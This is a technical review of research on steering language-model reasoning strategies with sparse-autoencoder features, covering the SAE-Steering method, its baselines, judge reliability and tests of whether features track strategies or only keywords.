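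A backtracking feature might similarly combine doubt, a reference to earlier text and a contrast word such as "but". It would then be a mixed control vector, as defined for differences of means, even if the SAE it came from reconstructed activations extremely well. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and suggest trying several and choosing the one that suits the task.

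Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that dictionaries of the same size also differ when the SAEs are trained identically except for their random starting values. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one MLP in Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), only 30 per cent of the features appeared across different runs. TopK SAEs varied more between runs than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same level of sparsity.

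Fang and colleagues use a TopK SAE and don't report a second training run, so another run might not find their backtracking feature. If it didn't, the feature could still be useful for steering, since several different directions can increase backtracking, but there would be less reason to call it the model's own representation of backtracking. Training several SAEs, selecting a backtracking feature from each, and comparing the features' directions and off-target effects would help show how much the feature depends on the training run.

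### What the dictionary leaves out

No SAE rebuilds hidden states perfectly, and adding features yields diminishing returns. In Leask and colleagues' series, a dictionary 128 times as large reduced the squared error only from 2.72 to 1.14. Researchers often report explained variance instead of squared error. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 if the SAE does no better than always returning the average hidden state.

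The reconstruction error doesn't damage the text when Fang and colleagues steer, because they add the feature's direction to the original hidden state, not the rebuilt one. But if part of what distinguishes backtracking lies in that error, no feature in the dictionary contains that part. Fang and colleagues don't report the reconstruction error of their SAEs, and even a low error would be weak evidence about individual features.

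In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data in which they knew the true directions. Each example combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and they trained the SAEs with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some concepts were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all belonging to the most frequent concepts. The fourth, the TopK SAE, recovered 43 per cent, rising to 99.9 per cent when all concepts were equally frequent.

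The result is encouraging for frequent strategies such as backtracking and for Fang and colleagues' choice of TopK. But Korznikov and colleagues found no comparable advantage for TopK on real hidden states. The artificial data are also probably much more crowded than a real hidden state. By the earlier estimate, 20 random directions active at equal strength in 100 dimensions typically disturb another concept's readout by √20/10, or 0.45 of that strength, compared with 0.11 for 50 directions in 4,096 dimensions. But the artificial concepts occurred independently of one another, unlike reasoning strategies.

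### Comparisons with random and simple baselines

Nobody knows the true directions in real hidden states, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether SAEs with partly random components would pass these tests as well. One version kept the decoder directions fixed at random values, and another did the same with the encoder rows. In a third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

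The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features in Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters). The probing test measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as a programming language or a news topic. The editing test alters feature strengths to change one fact, such as placing Paris in Japan, and checks whether related facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same.

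| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version's features were also nearly as easy to interpret as those of the fully trained SAE. Given a written description of a feature, GPT-4o-mini correctly predicted whether the feature would be active on a text 88 per cent of the time for the soft-frozen version and 90 per cent for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests don't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features, though they present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

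The directions in the soft-frozen version are only partly random and could still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that starting point, which is far more than chance would produce. The versions with fully random components did considerably worse at editing, the test closest to steering. Across two models and several layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the partly random ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training therefore helps, but a convincing description of a feature is weak evidence that its direction represents only the concept described.

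A similar check would be useful for reasoning strategies. Researchers could build a soft-frozen SAE, select a backtracking feature by the usual procedure and compare its steering effects with those of the backtracking feature from a fully trained SAE. Completely random directions would be much easier for the trained feature to beat. Among 65,536 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the one closest to the backtracking direction would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with it, so nearly all of the added vector would be irrelevant to backtracking.

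Korznikov and colleagues also cite AxBench (2025), a steering benchmark on which Wu, Arora and colleagues found that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Arad and colleagues (2025) reply that much of the shortfall comes from choosing the wrong features, and that choosing features by their effect on the model's output restores much of the steering performance.

That reply is plausible because an SAE's encoder determines when a feature is active, while the feature's effect as a control vector depends on its decoder direction and on how the rest of the model processes it. Absorption can make that effect differ from what the feature's activations suggest. The feature for "short", for example, also carried information about the letter S. Fang and colleagues likewise select features by their effect on the output, first on the scores of words typical of a strategy and then on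 the generated text. This should find directions that increase the use of a strategy, but a feature that merges backtracking with uncertainty could pass both tests.

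## SAE-Steering and its test against ordinary control vectors

Steering with a dictionary of 65,536 features requires finding the right one. Fang and colleagues propose a method for this called SAE-Steering. It first keeps the features that favour words typical of a strategy, then steers with each of them and picks the one that most often increases the strategy's use.

### Keywords for each strategy

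To find the typical words, the researchers had Qwen3-8B write 100 responses to AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. The first author read the responses and picked out 50 passages that clearly showed each of the five strategies, which took three to four hours. The researchers then listed the 20 most frequent words in each set of passages and pruned the lists by hand. For problem understanding, they dropped neutral words such as "the" and "and", which left 11 candidates, including "number", "find" and "boxed". They kept the five they associated most strongly with restating a question.

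| Strategy | Keywords |
|---|---|
| Problem understanding | problem, question, reads, says, statement |
| Procedural planning | decomposition, let, need, planning |
| Backtracking | back, earlier, initial, previous |
| Multi-perspective verification | another, approach, case, example |
| Hypothesis reasoning | assume, if, maybe, perhaps, suppose |

Fang and colleagues criticise Venhoff and colleagues for relying on labelled reasoning steps, but their method also starts from labelled passages. Labelling mistakes do less harm in Fang's method because it uses only the words in the passages, and the passages' hidden states never enter the control vector. One mislabelled passage in 50 would hardly change which words are most frequent.

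Several keywords are ambiguous. "Let" can introduce a plan, as in "let me find the area first", or just a variable, as in "let x be the length", and "if" appears in most mathematical arguments. To test how much word choice matters, the researchers asked three language models to suggest ten keywords each for problem understanding. Each model suggested at least three of the five human choices, and the method still found the target features with alternatives such as "asks", "given" and "clarify". They report this test only for problem understanding, whose keywords are probably the least ambiguous of the five lists.

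### Scoring every feature by its words

Because the vector goes in after the last layer, the dot products of a feature's direction with the unembedding columns show which words it favours. A single matrix multiplication gives them for all features:

L = DᵀU

Here D is the SAE's decoder matrix and U is the model's unembedding matrix. Row i of L shows how much feature i raises the logit of each token in the vocabulary, per unit of steering strength. Computing L doesn't require the model to generate any text.

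A feature passes the first stage if it meets two conditions:

- At least two of the ten tokens it raises most are keywords for the strategy.
- It raises each of those keywords by more than 0.1.

If the ten tokens that a feature raises most include "another", at 0.30, and "approach", at 0.20, the feature meets the criteria for multi-perspective verification. It would fail if "approach" were at 0.08, or if "another" were the only keyword among the ten, however high its value. Looking only at the top ten excludes features that raise the keywords but raise many unrelated words even more.

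Steering multiplies a feature's contribution to a token's logit, so even a contribution at the 0.1 threshold can matter. At a strength of 15, it adds 1.5 to the logit, which makes the token about 4.5 times as likely relative to a token the feature doesn't affect (again leaving aside the rescaling step before the unembedding).

The rule kept 143 features for the distilled Llama model (0.2 per cent of its dictionary) and 357 for Qwen3-8B (0.5 per cent). An even split across the five strategies would give each about 29 candidates in the Llama model and 71 in Qwen3-8B.

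### Ranking the candidates by their effect

The second stage uses 50 unfinished responses to past AIME problems. For each candidate feature, the model continues every response for 512 tokens, once with steering and once without. The model always picks the most likely token, so the two continuations differ only because of the steering. GPT-4o then judges whether the steered text shows more of the target strategy, and the feature with the highest control effectiveness over the 50 cases becomes the control vector.

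The first stage is necessary because this one takes a lot of compute. Testing all 65,536 features on 50 cases would take almost 3.3 million steered continuations for each strategy. Testing the Llama model's 143 candidates takes 7,150 in total.

Testing the effect directly is sensible because simpler rankings can be misleading. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features with the highest statistical importance scores are not always the best ones for steering. Adding more top-ranked features did not consistently improve the results, and beyond some point the weak or harmful features outweighed the useful ones.

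Each feature also gets its own steering strength. For each validation case, the downward search starts at α = 15 and lowers it until the text stops repeating, and the feature's α is the average of these values. If three cases stop repeating at 15, 12 and 9, for instance, α is 12, which is still too strong for the third. The rule therefore sets each feature's strength about as high as it can go without making the text repeat.

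### Control effectiveness compared with three other methods

For the main test, Fang and colleagues sampled 200 responses to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, and 200 to GPQA science questions. They compared SAE-Steering with three other methods on both models. Logit Boosting directly raises the logits of the strategy's keywords. Think Intervention inserts a written instruction into the middle of the reasoning. Vector Steering is Venhoff and colleagues' difference-of-means method.

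GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged each pair of continuations and decided by majority vote. The table shows the average control effectiveness across the two models and five strategies.

| Method | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Logit Boosting | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Think Intervention | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Vector Steering | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| SAE-Steering | 0.76 | 0.87 |

SAE-Steering beat Vector Steering by 14 percentage points on AIME and 15 on GPQA, slightly less than the "over 15%" in the abstract. The features also worked on questions unlike those used to select them, including GPQA's questions on biology, physics and chemistry. On FinQA, a set of financial questions, SAE-Steering averaged 0.84 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.72 for Vector Steering. All four methods did better on GPQA than on AIME. The researchers suggest this is because reasoning on GPQA is about half as long and therefore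 easier to control.

The averages hide large differences between strategies. Each cell in the next table gives the control effectiveness of Vector Steering, then that of SAE-Steering.

| Strategy | Llama, AIME | Llama, GPQA | Qwen, AIME | Qwen, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem understanding | 0.69 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.94 | 0.74 / 0.92 | 0.89 / 0.94 |
| Procedural planning | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.85 / 0.92 | 0.89 / 0.95 |
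| Backtracking | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.61 / 0.78 | 0.55 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.81 |
| Multi-perspective verification | 0.48 / 0.76 | 0.52 / 0.93 | 0.51 / 0.70 | 0.55 / 0.82 |
| Hypothesis reasoning | 0.34 / 0.41 | 0.51 / 0.70 | 0.52 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.89 |

With the Llama model on AIME, the gap was 0.28 for multi-perspective verification but only 0.02 for backtracking. The gap for verification was at least 0.19 in all four columns, while the gap for backtracking ranged from 0.01 to 0.23 with no clear pattern. For planning, the gap was at most 0.07, partly because the ordinary vectors already worked well.

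This pattern doesn't fit the simple account that SAE-Steering helps most where the ordinary vector is most mixed. Backtracking has the best evidence of mixing, since Venhoff and colleagues found that its vector resembles the one for uncertainty, yet it gained almost nothing in two of the four columns. However, control effectiveness may not reveal such mixing, because added doubt can itself make a model backtrack.

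Hypothesis reasoning was the hardest strategy to control in the Llama model. For this strategy, an inserted instruction worked better than Vector Steering in all four columns. On AIME, the instruction came within 0.02 of SAE-Steering in the Llama model and within 0.04 in Qwen3-8B.

SAE-Steering also beat Logit Boosting, by 35 percentage points on AIME and 38 on GPQA. In one example, boosting "another" made the model write "m=another value" and keep testing values of m, while the SAE feature made it look for a different approach. Fang and colleagues conclude that their features contain more than keywords. The comparison shows that boosting a handful of keywords isn't enough, but a feature added after the last layer also works by changing word scores, though for far more words at once.

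### How reliable the judges are

Three people compared 200 steered continuations, 40 for each strategy, with the unsteered ones. The model judges agreed with them 82 per cent of the time, ranging from 75 per cent for planning to 85 per cent for problem understanding and verification.

Disagreement in 18 per cent of cases does not by itself undermine the 14-point gap, because random mistakes would make the gap look smaller. Suppose the judges are wrong 18 per cent of the time, whatever the right answer is. A method that succeeds in 80 per cent of cases would then score 69 per cent, and one that succeeds in 60 per cent would score 56 per cent, so a true gap of 20 points would look like 13. Mistakes could produce a false advantage only if they favoured one method, for example because its texts contained more phrases that judges associate with a strategy.

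GPT-4o could be a source of such favouritism because it both ranked the features and helped judge the test. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation without it, counting a success only when both other judges agreed. SAE-Steering still led by 0.72 to 0.58 on AIME and by 0.82 to 0.69 on GPQA. The confidence intervals for single strategies were mostly about ±0.06 or ±0.07, so chance could easily explain the Llama model's backtracking gap on AIME, but not its verification gap. Those intervals may be somewhat too narrow for AIME because the 200 responses come from only 60 problems.

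Another weakness is that the judges' instructions reveal which text is which. They describe an intervention meant to strengthen a strategy, label the two texts "before" and "after", and suggest counting how often the strategy appears in each. This may make the judges more likely to find an increase, which could raise the scores of all four methods without affecting their order.

The scores are also hard to interpret without knowing what an irrelevant change would score. Almost any vector strong enough to change the text will sometimes increase the use of a strategy by accident. For example, if a response backtracks twice and a random change makes one, two or three instances equally likely, the count rises a third of the time. The actual rate is unknown and probably depends on the strategy. It may be low for backtracking in Qwen3-8B, where inserted instructions scored only 0.12 on AIME.

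### Selecting features by activity or by effect

An alternative to the first stage is to choose features by when they are active. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, developed a measure for this, called ReasonScore. They looked for words that DeepSeek-R1 uses much more often in its reasoning than ordinary worked solutions do, left out words that are common in books, and settled on a list of ten. They then scored each SAE feature by how much of its activity occurs near these words:

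ReasonScore = a × H^0.7 − b

Here a is the feature's share of all feature activity near the listed words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and b is its share everywhere else. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words. It is 1 if the feature responds to all ten equally and 0 if it responds to only one.

Suppose a feature accounts for 0.4 per cent of the activity near the listed words and 0.1 per cent elsewhere. If it responds equally to all ten words, its score is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 per cent. If it responds equally to only two of them, H is 0.30 and the score falls to about 0.07 per cent.

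Galichin and colleagues applied this to an SAE trained after layer 19 of the same distilled Llama model. They examined the 200 highest-scoring features by hand, looking at the texts that activated each one and the words it promoted, and judged that 46 represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Steering with the best of these raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.3 to 66.7 per cent, or four more problems out of 30. But in a first test of all 46 on MATH-500, only nine improved accuracy by half a point or more, and eight lowered it by more than two points.

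Fang and colleagues compared ReasonScore with their own first stage. They selected the same number of features with each method and measured precision, the share of selected features that control a strategy.

| Method | Llama model | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonScore | 0.33 ± 0.08 | 0.27 ± 0.04 |
| First stage of SAE-Steering | 0.61 ± 0.08 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |

Selecting features by the words they promote roughly doubled the precision. The researchers don't say how effective a feature had to be to count as a success. ReasonScore was also designed to find features involved in reasoning generally. Its factor H favours features that respond to many kinds of reasoning word, which is a disadvantage when looking for a feature for a single strategy.

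Still, there is independent evidence that a feature's activity is a poor guide to how well it steers. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to certain tokens, from output features, which make certain tokens more likely. To compute a feature's output score, they steer with it after the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how much this promotes the words that the logit lens associates with the feature. In two Gemma 2 models, few features did both well. One feature in an early layer responded strongly to the word "primary". Steering with it had little visible effect at moderate strength, but at high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

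Their results also show how much selection can change a comparison between methods. They tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on AxBench, the benchmark where simple baselines had beaten SAEs.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
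| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

At layer 20, SAE features did slightly worse than the difference of means without selection and much better with it. The SAE was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from selection, not from better separation of concepts. At layer 31, the SAE features did better even without selection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) likewise reports that selecting features by their effect on the output improves steering across three models and five types of SAE.

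### Which layers contain usable features

Fang and colleagues also trained SAEs on layers of Qwen3-8B before the last one and applied the same procedure. Few features from layers 0 to 11 passed the first stage, but many from layers 23 to 35 did. The three best features for each strategy controlled the text poorly in early layers but well in layers beyond 20. The researchers consider this consistent with earlier findings that models represent abstract reasoning concepts mainly in their deeper layers.

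The procedure itself could produce much of this pattern. Its first stage compares a feature's direction with the unembedding columns, and directions in late layers are more likely to line up with those columns because little computation remains before the output. A feature in an early layer might cause backtracking through the later layers without pointing towards any backtracking word. Such directions seem to exist, since vectors computed from a base model can make its reasoning-trained version backtrack although they don't point towards the words for it. The first stage would discard such features before anyone tested their effect.

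Control effectiveness stayed fairly stable from layer 20 onwards, so the method does not depend on adding the vector at the very end of the network.

### Correcting wrong answers

The abstract also reports "a 7% absolute accuracy improvement" from steering, which comes from a test of whether steering could correct wrong answers. The researchers sampled eight responses to every problem in MATH-500, AIME 2025 and GPQA, and kept only the incorrect ones. They added the word "wait" to the end of the faulty reasoning to make the model continue, then steered what came next.

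Different cases need different strategies, so the researchers trained a small network, the router, to choose among 15 features, three for each strategy. The router converts the current hidden state and each feature into vectors and picks the feature whose vector has the highest dot product with the hidden state's vector. Its training data came from 4,919 other mathematics problems. For wrong answers to these problems, they steered with each feature, sampled eight new responses and recorded how many were correct. Training then raised the dot product for features that had led to a correct answer and lowered it for the others.

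The table shows the share of wrong answers that each method corrected. Self-Reflection prompts the model to reflect on its answer and write a new one, while Budget Forcing adds "wait" without steering.

| Method | Llama: MATH-500 | Llama: AIME 2025 | Llama: GPQA | Qwen: MATH-500 | Qwen: AIME 2025 | Qwen: GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reflection | 14% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 4% | 7% |
| Budget Forcing | 21% | 1% | 6% | 18% | 7% | 5% |
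| Vector Steering | 22% | 2% | 9% | 21% | 8% | 8% |
| SAE-Steering | 33% | 6% | 12% | 24% | 14% | 12% |

The 7 points are the average difference between SAE-Steering and Budget Forcing, so they measure the benefit of steering over thinking for longer, not a 7-point rise in the models' accuracy on these tests. The Llama model got 495 of its 4,000 responses on MATH-500 wrong. SAE-Steering corrected 59 more of those than Budget Forcing did, which is 12 per cent of the wrong responses but 1.5 per cent of the total. On AIME 2025, SAE-Steering corrected nine of the Llama model's wrong answers and Budget Forcing corrected two. For Qwen3-8B, the counts were ten and five.

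In practice, even this benefit would require knowing which answers are wrong. The researchers don't report how the same steering affects correct answers, and the model might abandon some of them.

SAE-Steering beat Vector Steering by an average of 5 points. The advantage was clear for the Llama model on MATH-500, where the confidence intervals don't overlap, but several of the other gaps are small compared with their intervals. The researchers don't say how Vector Steering chose a strategy for each problem. If it had no router, part of SAE-Steering's lead could come from better choices of strategy rather than better vectors.

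### Suppressing verification

Fang and colleagues also tested whether subtracting a feature suppresses its strategy. They tested only verification, subtracting its feature at every token while the Llama model solved AIME 2024 problems.

| | Without steering | Feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of multi-perspective verification per response | 13 | 9 |
| Length of reasoning (tokens) | 14,000 | 12,000 |
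| Accuracy | 0.4667 | 0.4333 |

Verification fell by 30 per cent, but the responses were also shorter. Per 1,000 tokens, it fell by 19 per cent, from about 0.93 uses to 0.75. The vector might suppress verification, which then shortens the reasoning, or it might shorten the reasoning in general, removing some verification in the process. Counting backtracking and planning in the same responses would help distinguish these explanations.

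The fall in accuracy is too small to interpret. With one response to each of the 30 problems, it would amount to 13 correct answers instead of 14. The researchers suggest that suppressing a strategy throughout the response may be too crude, because some of the removed checks would have been useful. That is plausible, but a difference of one answer is very little evidence for it.

### Whether the results show disentanglement

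Fang and colleagues attribute SAE-Steering's advantage to the SAE separating concepts that the ordinary control vectors mix. Their results show that the method finds effective control vectors, but the comparison changes several things besides the separation of concepts.

Selection is the most important of the others. Each SAE feature in the main test was the best of perhaps dozens of candidates, chosen for the property that the test measures. The researchers describe no such selection for the ordinary vectors. If the candidates' true effectiveness averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a researcher picked the best of 29 by testing each on 50 cases, the winner's true effectiveness would typically be about 0.77. Selection alone could therefore produce a 17-point gap, even if the average candidate were no better than an ordinary vector. The real candidates seem to vary a lot, since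 only 52 to 61 per cent of them could control a strategy at all.

Testing on new problems prevents lucky validation scores from inflating the results, but it doesn't remove this advantage. The selected feature is still better than the average candidate, and an ordinary vector selected in the same way might be too.

Steering strength may also have differed. The search from 15 downwards sets each feature's strength close to the point where the text starts repeating itself. The researchers describe this search only for features and don't report the strength or layer they used for the ordinary vectors. If those vectors were weaker than they could have been, that alone would make them control the text less often.

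More fundamentally, control effectiveness does not measure how well the strategies are separated, because the judges counted only the target strategy. The researchers' example of steered reasoning on a geometry problem gives some reason to look for off-target effects. The text steered towards planning begins with "Let me check one more thing", which sounds like verification. The text steered towards hypothesis reasoning goes back to the required form of the answer, which is part of problem understanding. The unsteered model might have done the same, and one example can't establish an effect. A cross-effect matrix could, but the researchers don't report one.

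They also don't report testing random directions or random features. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) includes such a control for the same distilled Llama model. Steering with an SAE feature for surprise or realisation in conversation doubled accuracy on a counting task. To check whether that particular feature mattered, the researchers also steered with two random features, one related to conversation and one not.

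### What a matched comparison would need

A fair test would give both methods the same number of candidates. Researchers could produce candidate difference-of-means vectors by varying the labelled passages, the comparison passages and the model that does the labelling. They would then rank them on the same 50 cases, with the same judge, layer and search for α. With 29 candidates for each of five strategies, this would take 7,250 steered continuations, about as many as for the Llama model's SAE features.

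Selection would help only if the candidates differed from one another. Vectors computed from overlapping sets of passages might be nearly identical, and then picking the best would achieve little. The SAE would then have an advantage, because its dictionary contains many different directions. But that advantage would come from variety and wouldn't show that any one direction represents a single strategy.

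Random directions should go through the same selection. The best of 29 random directions will do better than a typical one, so it is a fairer baseline than a single random vector. Random features from the SAE would be a stricter test, since they resemble real hidden states more closely.

To measure separation, judges would count all five strategies in every text without knowing which texts were steered. Researchers would also need to compare the methods at strengths that increase the target strategy equally, because stronger steering usually affects the other strategies more too. For example, suppose an SAE feature adds four uses of verification to a response, an ordinary vector adds two, and each also adds one use of backtracking. If the effects grow in proportion to strength, the ordinary vector would need twice the strength to add four uses of verification, and would then add two of backtracking.

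If SAE-Steering's advantage comes from selection, well-chosen ordinary vectors should control the target strategy about as often as the SAE features do in such a test. If it comes from separating concepts, the SAE features should change the other four strategies less for the same increase in the target strategy.

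## Whether the features carry strategies or only their typical words

A feature can make a model backtrack more often without representing backtracking. It may only promote words that often introduce backtracking, such as "wait" and "earlier". A model that has just written "Wait" tends to reconsider its last step, so steering with such a feature would look like control over the strategy itself. A feature may also track only these words, and so be active wherever they occur, even when the model isn't backtracking.

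The possibility that the features carry only a strategy's typical words seriously challenges Fang and colleagues' account, because the first stage of SAE-Steering keeps only features that raise the scores of a strategy's keywords. If those features represent little beyond the keywords, the SAE has separated the vocabulary of the five strategies, but not necessarily the strategies themselves.

### Three criteria for a reasoning feature

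Ma and colleagues tested whether supposed reasoning features merely track words. They count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- Reasoning specificity: it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
- Non-spurious correlation: it stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
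- Semantic invariance: its activity stays much the same when somebody rewrites the reasoning in different words.

A feature that detected only the word "wait" would easily meet the first criterion, since "wait" is common in reasoning traces and rare elsewhere, but it would fail the other two.

To find candidate features, Ma and colleagues compared reasoning traces with ordinary web text. They split 1,000 texts from each source into chunks of 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each chunk. They then calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the activations follow a bell curve, a d of 0.8 means the feature is more active on the reasoning text in 71 per cent of random pairs, and a d of 0.2 means 56 per cent. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they kept the 100 features with the largest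 d. The average d of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04.

One of their SAEs, which Galichin and colleagues trained after layer 19 of the distilled Llama model, closely resembles the one that Fang and colleagues use. The two SAEs have the same dictionary size and the same two sources of training text.

### Inserting words into ordinary text

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues identified the tokens on which it was most active and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. They placed three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or replaced random words with them. They also tried inserting sequences of two or three tokens, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. A genuine reasoning feature should barely activate on any of these texts.

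They classified each feature by its strongest reaction, again measured as Cohen's d. The table shows how many of the 100 candidates fell into each class in five of the configurations.

| Model and layer | Reasoning data | Large effect (0.8 or more) | Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | Small (0.2 to 0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama 8B, layer 19 | Mathematics | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
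| Distilled Llama 8B, layer 19 | General questions | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | Mathematics | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | General questions | 6 | 4 | 33 | 57 |

Ma and colleagues report that 45 to 90 per cent of the candidates reacted in their 14 main configurations, including small effects. Eight further configurations, with other models or other ways of ranking the candidates, widen the range to between 43 and 96 per cent. If we count only medium and large effects, the range is 29 to 75 per cent in the main configurations and only 8 to 20 per cent in the two Gemma 2 models. Sensitivity to single words therefore differs greatly between models and SAEs.

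The effects are still substantial in most configurations. In the main ones, the inserted tokens raised activations by an average d of 0.52 to 1.47, so a few words often raised the features' activations by about as much as the difference between reasoning and web text.

The test somewhat favors the explanation that the features carry only typical words, because it uses the strongest of at least six kinds of insertion. It also assumes that inserting a word doesn't change the meaning of the text, but "Wait" in the middle of a news article suggests that the writer is about to reconsider something. A feature that represented reconsidering could therefore react to it.

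### Searching for counterexamples

Features that ignore inserted words might still respond to a style or a longer phrase. Ma and colleagues therefore gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the texts on which such a feature was most active and asked it to guess the pattern behind them. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- Text without reasoning that fits the pattern. It counted if the feature reached more than half of its highest activation on the original reasoning.
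- A paraphrase of the original reasoning that avoids the pattern. It counted if the feature stayed below 5 per cent of that highest activation.

Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature and could stop early once it had three successful examples of each kind. It then classified the feature using all the results.

None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them as false leads with high confidence. None of the 126 features tested in the other configurations qualified either. Many responded to phrases that announce a step, such as "Let's break down" and "I need to figure out", or to the formal style of "We are given" and "The problem asks".

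Phrases like these also introduce the strategies that Fang and colleagues want to control. "I need to figure out" often begins a plan, and "The problem asks" often begins a restatement of the problem. A feature that responds to these phrases may help find planning or problem understanding in a trace, but it will miss a plan that the model words differently.

The test is strict because a capable language model searches repeatedly for cases where a feature fails, and the feature has to withstand every attempt. It would help to know how a feature for an uncontroversial concept, such as Python code, does on the same test. The criteria also concern reasoning in general, but a strategy can occur outside reasoning text. "I left my keys at the office, so I turned round at the station" describes noticing a mistake and going back. If a backtracking feature activated on this sentence, Ma and colleagues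 would count it as a false positive, but someone who wants to control backtracking might not mind.

Paraphrasing raises a similar problem. A rewritten solution can keep every valid step but drop the point where the writer noticed an error and backtracked.

### Why a sparse code keeps a recurring cue

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect features that track words. They imagine a hidden state during reasoning as the sum of two parts:

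h = aw + rg

Here w is the direction of a cue that recurs in every trace, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The other part, g, stands for everything that varies between traces, such as the phrasing and the way the model divides the problem into steps. We treat g as a random combination of n other directions with an average squared length of 1, and r scales it. All the directions are orthogonal and the dictionary contains all of them, so any loss must come from the sparsity requirement.

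With an L1 penalty of λ, the best code reduces every strength by λ/2 and sets it to 0 if it was smaller than that. The cue is a single large number, so it survives as a − λ/2. The varying part consists of n numbers with a typical size of r/√n. As n grows, these numbers get smaller until most of them fall below λ/2 and disappear. Ma and colleagues prove that the average squared length of what remains is at most

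r² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / 2r

The table shows how much of each part's squared length the code keeps when a and r are both 1 and λ is 0.2. The values are calculated exactly rather than from the upper bound.

| Part of the hidden state | Typical strength per direction | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| The cue | 1 | 81% |
| Variation over 4 directions | 0.5 | 72% |
| Variation over 100 directions | 0.1 | 15% |
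| Variation over 400 directions | 0.05 | 1% |

The two parts are equally large in every row, and only the number of directions differs. This is not absorption, which requires one concept to imply another.

Fang and colleagues' SAE uses the TopK rule instead of a penalty. Ma and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the code keeps at most a share K(2 ln(2n) + 2)/n of the varying part, where n is the number of directions the variation covers. With K at 50, this limits the share to 24 per cent if n is 4,095, but only to 86 per cent if n is 1,000. If n is 100, the 50 largest strengths contain about 93 per cent of the squared length, so little would be lost. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how many dimensions the variation in backtracking has, and on how many of the 50 places other content takes up.

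More importantly, the result depends on the assumption that only the cue recurs. If every case of backtracking also contained a common component for returning to an earlier step, the code would keep that component for the same reason it keeps "wait". The theorem shows that sparse codes favour whatever is stable, but it doesn't establish whether vocabulary is the only stable part of backtracking. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, not as a full description of how SAEs learn.

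### Control without representation

Ma and colleagues chose features by how active they were on reasoning and on ordinary text, while Fang and colleagues chose the features in SAE-Steering by the words they promote and their effect on the output. Few features are good at both detecting and producing the same content, so the failure of Ma's features is weak evidence of how well Fang's can steer.

A feature can also control a behaviour that it doesn't represent. Budget Forcing sometimes corrects an answer just by adding the word "wait", and a feature that promotes "wait" could have the same effect. Ma and colleagues write that their results do not reduce the value of such features for intervention. They also leave open the possibility that a feature combines a typical word with some aspect of reasoning, or that many features together represent a reasoning process.

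They ran a small steering test on Gemma 3 12B, using the three features that best distinguished mathematical reasoning from web text. They added each feature's direction after layer 22, scaled to twice the feature's highest activation on the reasoning texts.

| Steering | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

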